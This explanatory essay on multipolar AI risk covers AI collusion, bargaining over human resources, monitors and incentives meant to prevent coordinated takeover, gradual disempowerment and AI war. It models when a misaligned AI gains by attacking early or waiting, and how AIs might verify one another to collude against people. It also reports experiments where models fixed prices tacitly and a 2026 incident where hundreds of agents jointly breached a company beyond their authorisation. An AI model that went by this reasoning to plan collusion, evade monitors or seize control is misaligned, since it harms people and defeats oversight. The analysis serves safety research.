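Rivals could also push a misaligned AI to attack before it is ready. An AI that wants to take over has a reason to wait while it gains money, knowledge and influence. But if other ambitious AIs keep appearing, it will face more competitors the longer it waits, and only one AI can get everything it wants.

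Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of defeating humanity today, and that this doubles every year until it reaches 100%. The number of equally strong AIs competing for control afterwards, including this one, starts at one and grows by 50% a year. The AI's chance of ending up in control is its chance of defeating humanity divided by that number. If it waits about six and a half years, it is certain to defeat humanity but has to compete with about 14 others. Waiting therefore raises its overall chance from 1% to nearly 7%.

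If the two growth rates are swapped, the AI should attack at once. After a year, its chance of defeating humanity rises to 1.5%, but there are now two competitors, so its overall chance falls to 0.75%, and it keeps falling each year after that. An AI that improves slowly would therefore have the strongest reason to gamble on an early attack, as would one whose developer was about to replace it with a new version that had different goals.

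On this argument, people should see many failed attacks before a successful one, and the failures would warn them to improve their defences. This is an advantage of having several AIs, but the argument depends on the extreme assumption that every AI wants total control and places no value on anything less. An AI content with a modest share of resources would be foolish to risk it for a 1% chance of total control. Two ambitious AIs might also agree to divide what they could get, if they could trust each other to keep the agreement.

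A long series of reckless attacks would be dangerous even if each one was unlikely to succeed. If a hundred AIs each made an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. People would be safer only if they learned enough from the early failures to make later attempts much less likely to work, and none of those failures was itself a catastrophe.

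## Would many AI systems restrain one another or combine?

Ambitious AIs that might fight one another for control could instead join forces to take it. Having many AIs protects people only if they don't combine in this way. For example, two misaligned AIs might have 100 units of capability each, while people have 150, counting the AIs they control. Each misaligned AI then faces 250 units of possible opposition, a margin of 0.4 (100/250). If the two combine, they have 200 units against 150, and the margin rises to 1.33 even though neither has become more capable.

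Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to combine in this way once they are clever enough to matter. Drexler, who proposed superintelligence as a collection of services, thinks people can make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish superintelligences. If he is right, people could safely get a lot of work from AIs they don't trust.

### Why AIs might side with one another

In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a few children trying to rule a city of sociopaths. The children are safe while the sociopaths fight among themselves, and they can use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. But the rewards stop working once the sociopaths can grab the chest.

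They have a similar objection to using some AIs to monitor others. A monitor must be clever enough to detect the other AI's deception, but a monitor that clever might betray people itself. This is a real difficulty, though it doesn't rule out every kind of monitor. A simple program can check whether an AI has overspent its budget or copied files it had no reason to open. It won't identify a subtle plot, but it may detect one of the steps.

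Yudkowsky and Soares think misaligned AIs would be especially tempted to collude if people were using them to solve the alignment problem. Success would give people an aligned superintelligence, and the misaligned AIs would lose their last chance to control the future. People could offer the AIs a generous share of that future in return for help, but the AIs would have to trust people to keep a promise that nobody could enforce once the work was finished.

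AIs that wanted to collude would need to trust one another too. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways they might do so:

- One AI could inspect another's mind to check that it was honest.
- If inspection was too hard, each AI could redesign itself so that others could easily see it was trustworthy.
- Two AIs could supervise the building of a third, which both trusted to represent their joint interests.

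People would find it hard to take part in such deals because, even if an AI invited them to help design the third system, they probably couldn't tell a fair design from one that would cheat them.

These methods may be difficult for AIs as well. An AI that reads a rival's code has to know that the rival is really running that code, perhaps on computers in a building it can't enter. Human researchers also can't yet reliably read the goals of a neural network. If AIs learned to do this first, they could make deals without us, but if people learned first, they could use the same methods to find the misaligned AIs.

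To build a joint successor, two AIs would have to solve the alignment problem themselves. Until they did, merging would be dangerous for them too, because the successor might betray them both. They might well find a solution before people did.

### How a bargain can turn two AIs into one

Two equally strong AIs, A and B, could take 100 units of resources between them, including 30 that now belong to people. If they fight, the fighting destroys 20 units and the winner takes the rest.

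| What A and B do | A gets | B gets | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight each other | 40 on average | 40 on average | 0 |
| Divide everything equally | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Divide everything except what people own | 35 | 35 | 30 |

Both AIs do better by dividing the resources than by fighting, and they do best if they also take what people own. Each would rather fight than leave people their 30 units. People have no say in the deal, and the AIs can agree to it without disliking them.

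People could change the result by reducing what the AIs would gain from robbing them. If people could destroy 40 of the 100 units before they lost, each AI would get only 30 by taking everything, but 35 by leaving people alone.

The AIs need not be equally strong. If A would beat B in a fight 70% of the time, fighting is worth an average of 56 units to A and 24 to B, so both would prefer to divide the resources 70 to 30. Two equally strong AIs that each wanted everything or nothing could draw lots. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a fight, but the winner would get 100 units instead of the 80 left after a fight. Two AIs would have nothing to bargain over only if their goals were exact opposites, so that whatever helped one harmed the other just as much.

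Now suppose A's goal is to build telescopes and B's is to prove theorems. They build a successor that will spend 70% of the resources on telescopes and 30% on computers to prove theorems, and they hand over their data centres to it. From then on, a single agent makes the decisions, so people can no longer use A and B against each other. If nobody else can challenge the successor, it is a singleton.

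A looser agreement might be almost as bad for people, because AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. Some hope that AIs would keep human courts, contracts and property law, since these already work and AIs would need something like them to trade, and that an AI might avoid robbing people for fear of a reputation as a thief. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody thinks a man is a thief because he takes eggs from his hens. In a closer precedent, the United States enforced contracts between its citizens while breaking many of its treaties with Native American nations.

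Human institutions would protect people better if AIs also depended on them. For example, if AIs and people owned shares in the same companies, cancelling people's shares might make the AIs' shares less secure. But AIs that could verify one another's honesty directly would have less use for human courts.

### Making collusion a bad bet

Drexler thinks the usual picture of people confronting a united group of AIs is a mistake. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which restates part of *Reframing Superintelligence*, he proposes dividing large projects into separate jobs for competing systems and letting people choose the plan. Specialised agents would then carry it out in small steps, while other systems check the budget and report to people.

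He lists conditions that help or hinder collusion among systems like these.

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | a few are enough | it needs many |
| Defectors | the plot can succeed without them | one can ruin it |
| Similarity | the AIs share a history and goals | they have different histories and opposed goals |
| Communication | any AI can contact any other | messages can travel only by a few routes |
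| Decisions | the AIs meet repeatedly and see what the others did | each makes a single decision and sees little |
| Knowledge | all of them know the situation | each knows only what its job requires |

Drexler thinks developers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions in the right-hand column. A company that wants reliable answers will ask several different systems and have others look for errors.

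Defectors can have a very large effect. Suppose ten AIs review a dangerous plan, and each has a 70% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the plan has about a 3% chance of passing when a single objection can stop it, and a 65% chance when it needs the support of only seven. If the ten are copies that see the same information and always make the same choice, the chance is 70% under either rule.

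A rule that lets any reviewer stop a plan can block many good plans. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of good plans, and their mistakes are independent, ten reviewers will block about 40% of them. A company in a hurry would be tempted to switch to a majority vote, which is much easier for colluding AIs to win.

Rewards for reporting a plot work by exploiting the AIs' doubts about one another. Suppose a successful plot is worth 10 to each of ten AIs, a failed plot is worth nothing, and the reward for reporting is 2. An AI does better by joining only if there is more than a 20% chance, by its own estimate, that the other nine will all keep quiet. If each of them is 70% likely to keep quiet, that chance is only 4%, and the AI does better by reporting the plot. If each is 90% likely, the chance is 39%, and it does better by joining.

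The same reward can therefore succeed or fail depending on how much the AIs trust one another. People benefit when the AIs don't fully trust one another, but much of that distrust would disappear if the AIs could inspect one another's minds. People could also raise the reward above 10, because one informer keeps the whole reward while ten plotters have to divide what they take. Rewarding informers is a partial answer to the story about the children, but only while people can still protect the treasure chest.

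Mutual inspection could also help people. AIs that cared about human survival could use it to prove this to one another and form a coalition without the risk of infiltrators. Whether the methods Yudkowsky and Soares describe would help or harm people depends partly on how many such AIs exist.

Drexler's claim is easier to defend than Yudkowsky and Soares's, because he needs only one workable arrangement to show that collusion isn't inevitable, whereas they would have to show that every arrangement fails. But an arrangement protects people only where developers use it, and commercial pressure doesn't always favour the one he describes. Customers want agents that can work for hours, remember what they have done and use the internet, and each of those features also makes it easier for agents to collude.

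### A network that amounts to one AI

A group of AIs could also become something like a single system without any of them planning it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Nenad Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term *patchwork AGI* for a network of specialist agents that is generally intelligent as a whole.

Their example is a financial report that no single agent can produce. One agent receives the request and divides up the work. A second finds news and company filings, a third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. A network that could do every kind of work people do in this way would be an AGI.

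Standards for communication between agents make this easier because they let one agent find and use another's skills without special software. The network's abilities might grow slowly as people add more agents, or suddenly if someone introduces a better coordinator. It might not need a coordinator if agents could buy skills from one another. People could also belong to the network. If agents hired people for physical or specialist jobs but the agents set all the objectives, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as a weaker kind of patchwork AGI.

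Since tests of single agents could miss such a network, Tomašev and his colleagues suggest watching for these signs:

- Groups of agents routinely complete tasks that no member could do alone, in a wide range of fields.
- The most capable groups complete increasingly difficult tasks.
- New collaborations between agents produce new abilities at a faster rate.
- Some agents settle into a stable cluster and exchange unusually large amounts of information.

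The first three are signs of capability, but not of a common purpose. A national economy can build an airliner, which no citizen could do alone, yet it has no goal of its own. A patchwork AGI might not have one either. It would be more like a single superintelligent agent if one coordinator came to direct most of the others, or if the members had similar goals that set them against people. A tight cluster might be an early sign of either, but it might also be a group of agents that work well together.

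*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models one way such a network might organise itself. Agents meet in pairs, and each can go ahead or give way. If both go ahead, each loses 1 point. If both give way, each gets 3. If only one goes ahead, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Without roles, self-interested agents end up choosing at random and average only 2.5. They would get 3 each if both always gave way, but then either could get 6 by going ahead. So they do better if they can tell from past behaviour which of them should go ahead.

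In the model, lasting roles appear when the product of four factors is greater than 1: how long agents keep their identities, how well they process information, how clearly they can see one another's status, and how strong the shared rules are. If the product is 1.6 and a platform halves how clearly agents can see one another's status, the product falls to 0.8 and the roles don't form. A platform's operator could therefore slow coordination without changing the agents' goals.

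Roles might develop one after another, which would give people time to react, or many might appear at once. Puelma Touzel calculates that small differences between agents would show in advance which pattern to expect. That would be a valuable warning, but the result comes from a much simplified mathematical model, not from real AI agents. The model also describes agents adopting complementary roles, which would make them more effective but wouldn't necessarily turn them against people.

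Tomašev and his colleagues propose four layers of defence against dangerous networks.

| Layer | What it is for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Setting the rules under which agents trade and cooperate | Limited access to the outside world; records that agents can't alter; automatic pauses; deposits that agents lose if they misbehave |
| Baseline agent safety | Keeping out agents that don't meet minimum standards | Resistance to malicious instructions; reliable off switches; a separate container for each agent |
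| Monitoring and oversight | Noticing new kinds of dangerous group behaviour | Live measures of risk; trained human overseers; searches for tight clusters of agents |
| Regulation | Giving outside authorities the power to enforce the rules | Legal liability; insurance; taxes on dangerous concentrations of computing power; international standards |

If each of the four layers independently missed one dangerous event in ten, together they would miss one in 10,000, but if the same weakness defeated every layer, they would still miss one in ten. Tomašev and his colleagues accept that the layers have to fail for different reasons. That may be hard to arrange, because the scheme relies on AIs to judge the work of other AIs and to react faster than people can. If copies of one model acted as traders, judges and monitors, collusion among them could defeat several layers at once.

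The incentives in the first layer would also work better against ordinary cheating than against a takeover. An agent that expects to keep trading has a good reason to protect its deposit, but that reason disappears if it expects to control the whole market next week. The automatic pauses and limits on outside access would matter more against a takeover, since they could stop the agent regardless of its goals.

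### Collusion in experiments

Language models already cooperate against people's interests in simple experiments. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether models from rival developers do so as readily as copies of one model. Four AI agents ran competing firms and set prices for 200 rounds. They could see the prices from the last 20 rounds but couldn't communicate. Their instructions were to maximise their own firm's long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation.

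Each firm's product cost 1.00 to make. Firms would charge about 1.33 under ordinary competition and about 2.05 in a perfect cartel. In the short run, a firm that cheated on the cartel by cutting its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduce each rival's to 0.08.

Lee used the cheapest models from four developers and ran each combination 20 times. When all four firms used Anthropic's Claude, they made 79% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn over ordinary competition. Firms using Google's Gemini made 72%, and those using DeepSeek's model made 24%. Firms using OpenAI's GPT model made none, but customers didn't benefit, because the average price drifted up to 2.62 and drove buyers away.

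The table gives the results for mixed markets. A negative figure means that the firms earned less than they would under ordinary competition.

| Models in the market | Extra profit, as a share of a perfect cartel's | Average for the same models in separate markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
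| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% |
| All four | 2% | 40% |

Mixing the models did not reliably prevent collusion. Gemini and Claude made more of the cartel's profit together than either made in a market of its own copies. With all four models, prices were close to the competitive level, which suggests that greater variety may help, but the evidence is weak. If mixing had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time in a single comparison, and about 12% of the time after Lee adjusted for making seven comparisons.

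Some of the apparent collusion was probably inertia. Every Gemini agent began by charging 3.00 and every Claude agent 2.50. Both groups lowered their prices in the early rounds and then mostly stopped reacting. After round 30, they responded to only about a fifth of new undercuts by cutting their own prices, whereas a real cartel usually has to punish members that undercut the others. In four of the 20 markets run entirely by Gemini, the price stayed at 3.00. Each firm in those markets made less than half of what it would have made by competing, but the agents described the unchanged price as stable cooperation.

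Lee also describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who paired models from OpenAI, xAI and Google in markets with two firms. Pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the agents not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. The enforcement result supports the case for human institutions, at least while people can still enforce those institutions' rules.

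Fixing prices is easier than planning a takeover together. The agents in these experiments met repeatedly, saw one another's prices and risked only a little profit in each round. Collusion also served the goal researchers gave them. In a takeover, an AI that trusted the wrong partner might lose everything and have no later round to respond in. The experiments show that models can cooperate without an explicit agreement, but not that they would take a serious risk for one another.

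*Colosseum* (2026) describes a different test, in which agents were supposed to cooperate but two of them also had a private channel. Nobody told the pair to collude, but for 57.89% of the models, the pair gained an advantage compared with a version in which all the agents talked in public. When researchers prompted the pair to collude, the figure rose to 78.95%.

The percentages fit 11 and 15 models out of 19. The unprompted result is weak evidence of collusion because the test counted any advantage above zero. If the private channel made no difference, random variation could put about half of the models above zero, and 11 out of 19 is only slightly more than half. The prompted result is much less likely to be due to chance. It shows that most of the models could collude when asked, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would do so unasked.

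An AI judge assessing the agents' behaviour was less likely to notice the unprompted cases. It gave a clearly worse rating to 10.53% of the models without the prompt and 78.95% with it. The difference may partly reflect hidden collusion that the judge missed and partly random advantages that involved no collusion.

### Copies or rivals?

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

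These agents were mostly copies of one model. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) names an unreleased OpenAI model as the main one involved and attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is strong evidence that hundreds of copies can act together in ways their developer has not authorised. It also shows that developers can't assume they have met Drexler's condition of limited communication. It provides very little evidence about whether OpenAI's models would join forces with Google's.

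Copies have some advantages as conspirators. They have had the same training, so each can predict the others fairly well, and an argument that convinces one will probably convince the rest. But copies don't always have the same interests. When a chess program plays a copy of itself, each side tries to win because its goal is its own victory. Copies are much more likely to cooperate if their goals concern the state of the world, or if each can do its own job better with the others' help.

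Models from rival developers have less in common, though shared data and methods may still give them similar faults. The pricing experiments are direct evidence about such models and suggest that having different developers is not enough to prevent tacit cooperation. A better test of the danger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares would let rival models plan a serious breach together and give each a chance to report it. The results would be more informative if researchers varied the reward for reporting and let some models inspect their partners first.

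The difference between copies and rivals also affects how to count AIs. If a million agents run on three companies' models, people may have only three largely independent systems that could restrain one another. A company that uses the same model to do its work and to check it may have no independent check. It could buy the checker from another developer, but it should test the two models together first, because in Lee's markets Gemini and Claude colluded more with each other than with their own copies.

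## Could humans lose control with no dominant system?

People could lose control of their future even if rival AIs never combined and none became dominant. Rivalry may stop one AI from taking everything, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to look after people. Firms and governments might come to need people so little that they stop serving them. AIs might also harm people while fighting one another, and with many powerful systems in the world, more people have the means to wreck it.

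### How people could become unnecessary

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues used the term *gradual disempowerment* for a slow loss of human influence that requires no plot and no sudden jump in AI ability. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. A medieval king who wanted an army needed peasants to grow its food, so he had some reason to keep them alive even though they had no vote. Institutions would lose this reason to serve people if machines could do the work more cheaply.

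In the economy, people would lose wages first, because a firm that replaces its clerks with AI can undercut one that doesn't. A firm whose managers take a day to approve a price will then lose business to one whose AI sets it in a second, so people also lose their say in what firms do. Investors might get a better return from data centres than from universities, and a less educated population would find it even harder to compete.

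AI would change culture too. Until now, political ideas could spread only through people, and an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AIs that write the news and keep lonely people company could spread ideas without that limit. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that Kulveit and colleagues also expect some AI-made content to manipulate people by exploiting their weaknesses.

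A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages and used AI for its police and army could ignore a general strike. Jedlička describes the end point of Kulveit's account as a "techno-bureaucratic state" that AI would run effectively but without democratic participation.

Each change makes the others more likely. Companies that profit from automation lobby for looser rules, and a government that depends on their taxes is inclined to agree. AI-written news can persuade voters that the new rules are sensible. The companies then automate more, and the government depends on them more. A country that held back might end up with a smaller economy and a weaker army than its neighbours.

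Oil states are a partial test of the political step, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxing citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it saved much of the money in a public fund. Good institutions can apparently survive when a government needs its taxpayers less. However, Norway still needed its people as workers, soldiers and officials, and AI might replace them in those roles too.

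There is better evidence that organisations will hand decisions to AI quickly. For example, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has grown rapidly, although an AI company is unusually keen to use AI. This growth is only weak evidence that such a change would be hard to reverse.

### Competition without a culprit

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. AI is easiest to train towards measurable goals. A police force that asks for fewer reported crimes, for example, might get an AI that discourages victims from reporting them. If this happened in schools, companies and ministries too, official figures could keep improving while life got worse, and people might eventually understand too little to fix it. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He also described a more violent ending, in which many AI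 systems have learned to seek influence, and so many fail or turn on people during one crisis that nobody can regain control.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how the decline could end in extinction. In his best-known story, companies automate their management and trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web" that makes everything it needs. As the web grows, it uses up or spoils things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and breathable air. People die out, although nobody intended to kill them.

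Critch calls a process "agent-agnostic" if it carries on much the same whichever agent does each part. If one company in the web refused to pollute a river, a competitor would take its orders and pollute it instead. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, recommends looking more at the structure of the market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, than at individual firms. On this view, aligning one company's AI would do little good, but a rule that bound every company might help a lot.

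One difficulty with the story is that these companies presumably have shareholders, who need breathable air. An aligned company would also automate everything and join the web, but it would still work for its owners, so it isn't obvious why it would poison them.

Companies might keep polluting even when it harms their owners, because the owners bear only part of the cost. If a factory earns a shareholder $100 and does $1 of damage to each of 1,000 people, including her, she gains $99 while the group as a whole loses $900. Governments know this problem well and have sometimes solved it, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. For Critch's story to happen, governments would have to fail as well as markets, and keep failing as the air gets worse. That is hard to believe while people still have political power, but much easier to believe if they have already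 lost it in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a reason to expect AIs to become less considerate over time. Natural selection acts on anything that varies and competes, including AI systems. Suppose 1% of companies use an AI that skips safety checks to save money. If its use grows 5% faster each month than a more careful rival's, it will have half the market in under eight years, or in about two years if its use grows 20% faster.

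Hendrycks expects selfish AIs to do best, but "selfish" has a broad meaning in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his work, applies the word to traits that expand AIs' influence at people's expense. An AI with no wish to gain power would still count as selfish if it helped people build a cleverer successor that was harder to understand.

The evolutionary argument is weaker when people do the selecting. People chose which wolves to breed, and dogs are friendlier than wolves. Customers will likewise reject an AI that cheats them. They have less reason to reject one that saves them money but harms someone else, and their preferences will matter less if AIs start choosing which AIs to buy from. Even if selection did give AIs more influence, it would take a further argument to show that people would die as a result.

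### Could ownership and law protect people?

Some critics think humanity could live comfortably without wages, as retired people with savings or pensions do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages would disappear, but replies that some people would still own capital, which would bring them a large income. A government could also tax AI companies and share the money out. If the law didn't let AIs own anything, all the wealth they produced would belong to some human.

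This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would become poor. But as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says, the owners would be a small fraction of people, and everyone else would depend on their generosity or on the state. Defenders of the hypothesis also doubt that shares in today's companies would be worth much after such a huge change, because the important companies might be new. They add that property rights seem safest to people in countries such as Britain and the United States, where governments have rarely confiscated much.

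People might lose influence even if their property is secure. In a hypothetical example, people own half of the world's capital, and automated funds with no human owners hold the rest. All capital earns 10% a year. People spend half their earnings, while the funds reinvest everything. After fifty years, people are over eleven times as rich, but their share of the capital has fallen from 50% to 9%. If the price of land has risen as fast as total wealth, they can afford less than a fifth as much land as before.

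A law against ownerless funds would prevent this, since someone would then own the other half too. But the government would have to keep the law in force even if other countries attracted investment by allowing such funds.

Another suggestion is to give everyone an aligned AI adviser, which could warn them that humans were losing control and help them prevent it. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that corporations and states would have AIs too. In its example, people now have 60% of the world's agency, roughly its capacity to get things done, and corporations and states have 20% each. If AI makes people five times as effective but makes corporations and states, which are richer, twenty times as effective, people's share falls to 27%, even though each person can do more than before.

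An adviser might also give advice that helps its owner but makes the general problem worse. If a shopkeeper's competitors have all replaced their staff with AI, a loyal adviser may tell her to do the same. It could also tell her to vote for a party that would restrict automation, but her one vote is unlikely to decide the election, and she has to keep paying her staff in the meantime.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the hypothesis depends on AIs being moderately misaligned. If AIs wanted power, they could take it, and if they cared about what people wanted in the long run, they would help people keep their influence. Defenders of the hypothesis answer that this depends on what "aligned" means. An AI that carried out humanity's considered wishes would probably solve the problem, but one that only did what its developer wanted might not. That seems right, because a developer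 can be happy with a product that leaves strangers with less power.

### Would people stand by?

Jedlička's main objection is that these accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down, such as people organising when they notice they are losing ground. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail can bring down even a sound one by withdrawing their money. People who expected AI to take their jobs might likewise strike or vote for bans long before it had taken many. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a *social singularity*, because the expectation of superintelligence could cause it even if superintelligence never arrived.

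A reader commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* says that people are usually short-sighted but sometimes act against their immediate incentives, as when they agreed to protect the ozone layer.

These are strong objections to the idea that decline is inevitable. But people's power to resist would shrink as the decline went on. Train drivers can win a strike because the trains stop without them, which wouldn't happen if the trains drove themselves. A successful movement would probably have to act early, while the harm was still mostly a forecast and cheap AI services were popular. Jedlička doesn't promise that resistance would end well, and he thinks the social conflict might be among the most serious disruptions that AI brings.

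Resistance also depends on people being able to tell when institutions are failing them. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether they can do this even now. If public understanding is already poor, people may not notice that a government has stopped serving them, or may disagree about how to correct it.

### From lost influence to extinction

Most steps in these accounts would take away people's influence without killing them. The right-hand column of the table lists what else would have to happen before everyone died.

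| Change | Direct effect on people | What else extinction would require |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all the work | No wages and no power to strike | Owners and governments stop supporting everyone else, and the owners die too |
| AI produces most of the culture | Less control over their own beliefs and wishes | People stop having children or accept their own replacement |
| Governments no longer need citizens | No political power | Rulers, or the AIs that replace them, let everyone die or kill them |
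| Automated industry takes over land and water | Poverty and illness | The damage reaches the whole planet and nobody stops it |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI to unemployment, and then to people being unable to afford what they need to survive. This could kill a great many people, but it wouldn't cause extinction by itself, since anyone who still owned capital could buy food. These deaths would also be cheap to prevent. Farming makes up roughly 4% of the world's output today, so at current prices, feeding everyone would take about 0.4% of an economy ten times as large. People would starve in a world that rich only if those in control were almost completely indifferent to them, or if competition for land made food far more expensive.

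In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 account, which Jedlička also criticises, society collapses instead of declining quietly. Manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption each do limited damage, but together they weaken society until it can't recover from further shocks. A collapse would kill many people, but it might also stop the AIs, because data centres can't run for long without electricity and spare parts. The survivors could then rebuild, unless the AIs had learned to maintain themselves.

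Gradual disempowerment is therefore much more likely to end in people losing influence than in extinction. If they could never regain that influence, the loss would still be an existential catastrophe.

### War between AIs

A war between AIs could kill people much faster. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Denis Saklakov begins with a single AI that can either cooperate with people, who might switch it off, or seize control. In one of his examples, the AI gains 1 unit of value for each period it keeps running, values each period 1% less than the one before, and has a 1% chance per period of being switched off. Cooperating is worth about 50 units to this AI. Seizing control is worth 99 units, minus whatever the AI loses in the fight, so it does better by fighting if it would lose less than about 49.

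Saklakov argues that people cannot have a stable peace with an AI that would lose nothing by fighting, because people who understood its incentives would try to switch it off first. He also conjectures that one such AI among several would be enough to cause conflict, because its first move would force the others to react. He does not prove this conjecture and leaves the question to future work.

The conjecture doesn't follow from the model of a single AI. That model assumes a takeover always succeeds, but in a multipolar outcome no AI can subdue the others. If an attack failed half the time and a failed attacker lost everything, attacking would be worth 49.5 units even if the fight itself caused no losses. Cooperating would be worth slightly more, so the AI wouldn't attack.

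Rivals can also give an AI more reason to attack. If fear of its rivals raised the AI's estimate of its chance of being destroyed in each period from 1% to 5%, waiting would be worth only about 17 units. It would then do better to attack, even with a one-in-five chance of success. The presence of many AIs could therefore deter an attack if they mainly reduce its chance of success, or provoke one if they mainly reduce the attacker's chance of surviving while it waits.

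Alignment might not prevent such a war. Saklakov suggests that two aligned AIs could fight over slightly different goals or a scarce resource both needed, even if neither wanted to harm people. But an AI that cared about people would have a strong reason to settle the dispute, so the danger is greatest if each AI is loyal only to its own government or company.

Saklakov doesn't model what a war would do to bystanders. During the Cold War, leaders on both sides lived in cities that a nuclear war would have destroyed, and they needed food like everyone else. An AI with copies of itself in several safe places might risk a year without harvests. It could also cause a famine by attacking a rival's power stations, since farms and food shops depend on the same electricity.

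At first, AIs would have their own reason to limit the damage from a war, because the most advanced chips come from a few delicate factories, and wrecking them would leave every AI short of hardware. This restraint would weaken once AIs could build new factories quickly. Even a terrible war might leave some people alive, especially in remote places, so extinction would require the destruction to reach almost everywhere or the winner to kill the survivors. The AIs might avoid war by merging, but people would then face a single system with no rivals.

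### A thousand people who could cause a catastrophe

AI might also put destructive technology within reach of many people. If each of N people independently has a chance P of causing a catastrophe in a given year, then:

**yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^N**

If 1,000 people each pose a one in 10,000 risk per year, the combined yearly risk is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. Over ten years, the risk is 63% if nothing changes. The world could therefore be in great danger even if almost everyone with access to the technology is harmless in any given year.

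| Situation | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, one in 10,000 each | 9.5% | 63% |
| Half of them lose access | 4.9% | 39% |
| All keep access, but defences stop nine in ten otherwise successful attacks | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Same defences, but 10,000 people have access | 9.5% | 63% |

Governments could reduce the number of people with access by restricting dangerous materials or the AI tools that make them easier to use. Protective technology of the kind Buterin favours could reduce each person's chance of success. But the last row shows that a tenfold increase in access can cancel out a defence that stops 90% of attacks. That possibility makes Bostrom's singleton attractive to some people, because it would have the power to stop dangerous acts everywhere.

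Halving the number of people roughly halves the yearly risk in this example, whereas Bostrom estimated that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the danger by only 5% or 10%. The two results are compatible because the effect of halving depends on how high the total risk is to begin with. If 100,000 people each had the same chance of causing a catastrophe as in this example, one would be almost certain within a year, and still 99% likely if half of them lost access. Halving the number helps a lot only when the total risk is neither close to certain nor already negligible, and Bostrom assumed that we don't know whether the risk is in that range.

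The total risk also depends on whether the thousand people's chances are independent. They might all depend on one method that has a 10% chance of working. If it works, each person has a one in 1,000 chance of using it each year, and if it doesn't, they are all harmless. Each person's average chance in the first year is still one in 10,000, but the total risk in that year is 6.3% instead of 9.5%. Over ten years it is about 10% instead of 63%, because a method that doesn't work this year won't work next year either.

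### How much would a superintelligence add?

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses a similar model to argue that people worry too much about superintelligent machines. He points out that a mind can do no harm if it has no way to affect the world. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he could kill a million people in two years because he controlled the Soviet security services. He could not have done so if he had lived in Switzerland. A new superintelligence would at first have only weapons that already existed, many of which people could use too. Sotos concludes that it would be just one more actor able to destroy civilisation.

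When each person's chance is small, the time by which civilisation has a 50% chance of having ended is:

**median survival time ≈ 0.69 ÷ (N × P)**

In Sotos's example, 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The median time until one of them does is 231 years. Adding one more actor with the same chance, human or machine, shortens that time by 28 days.

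The result changes greatly if the machine is more dangerous than a biologist. Sotos considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, a figure he regards as generous. In his model, that machine is as dangerous as 50,000 biologists. He thinks a world with that many dangerous people is more likely, and nearer, than a murderous superintelligence. But adding the machine to his original 3,000 biologists would cut the median time before civilisation ends from 231 years to about 13.

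The superintelligence adds little risk only if people are already extremely dangerous. If people had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within twenty years, it could raise that chance by at most one percentage point. In the example with 1,000 people, a superintelligence with a 5% yearly chance of ending civilisation would raise the total yearly risk from 9.5% to 14%.

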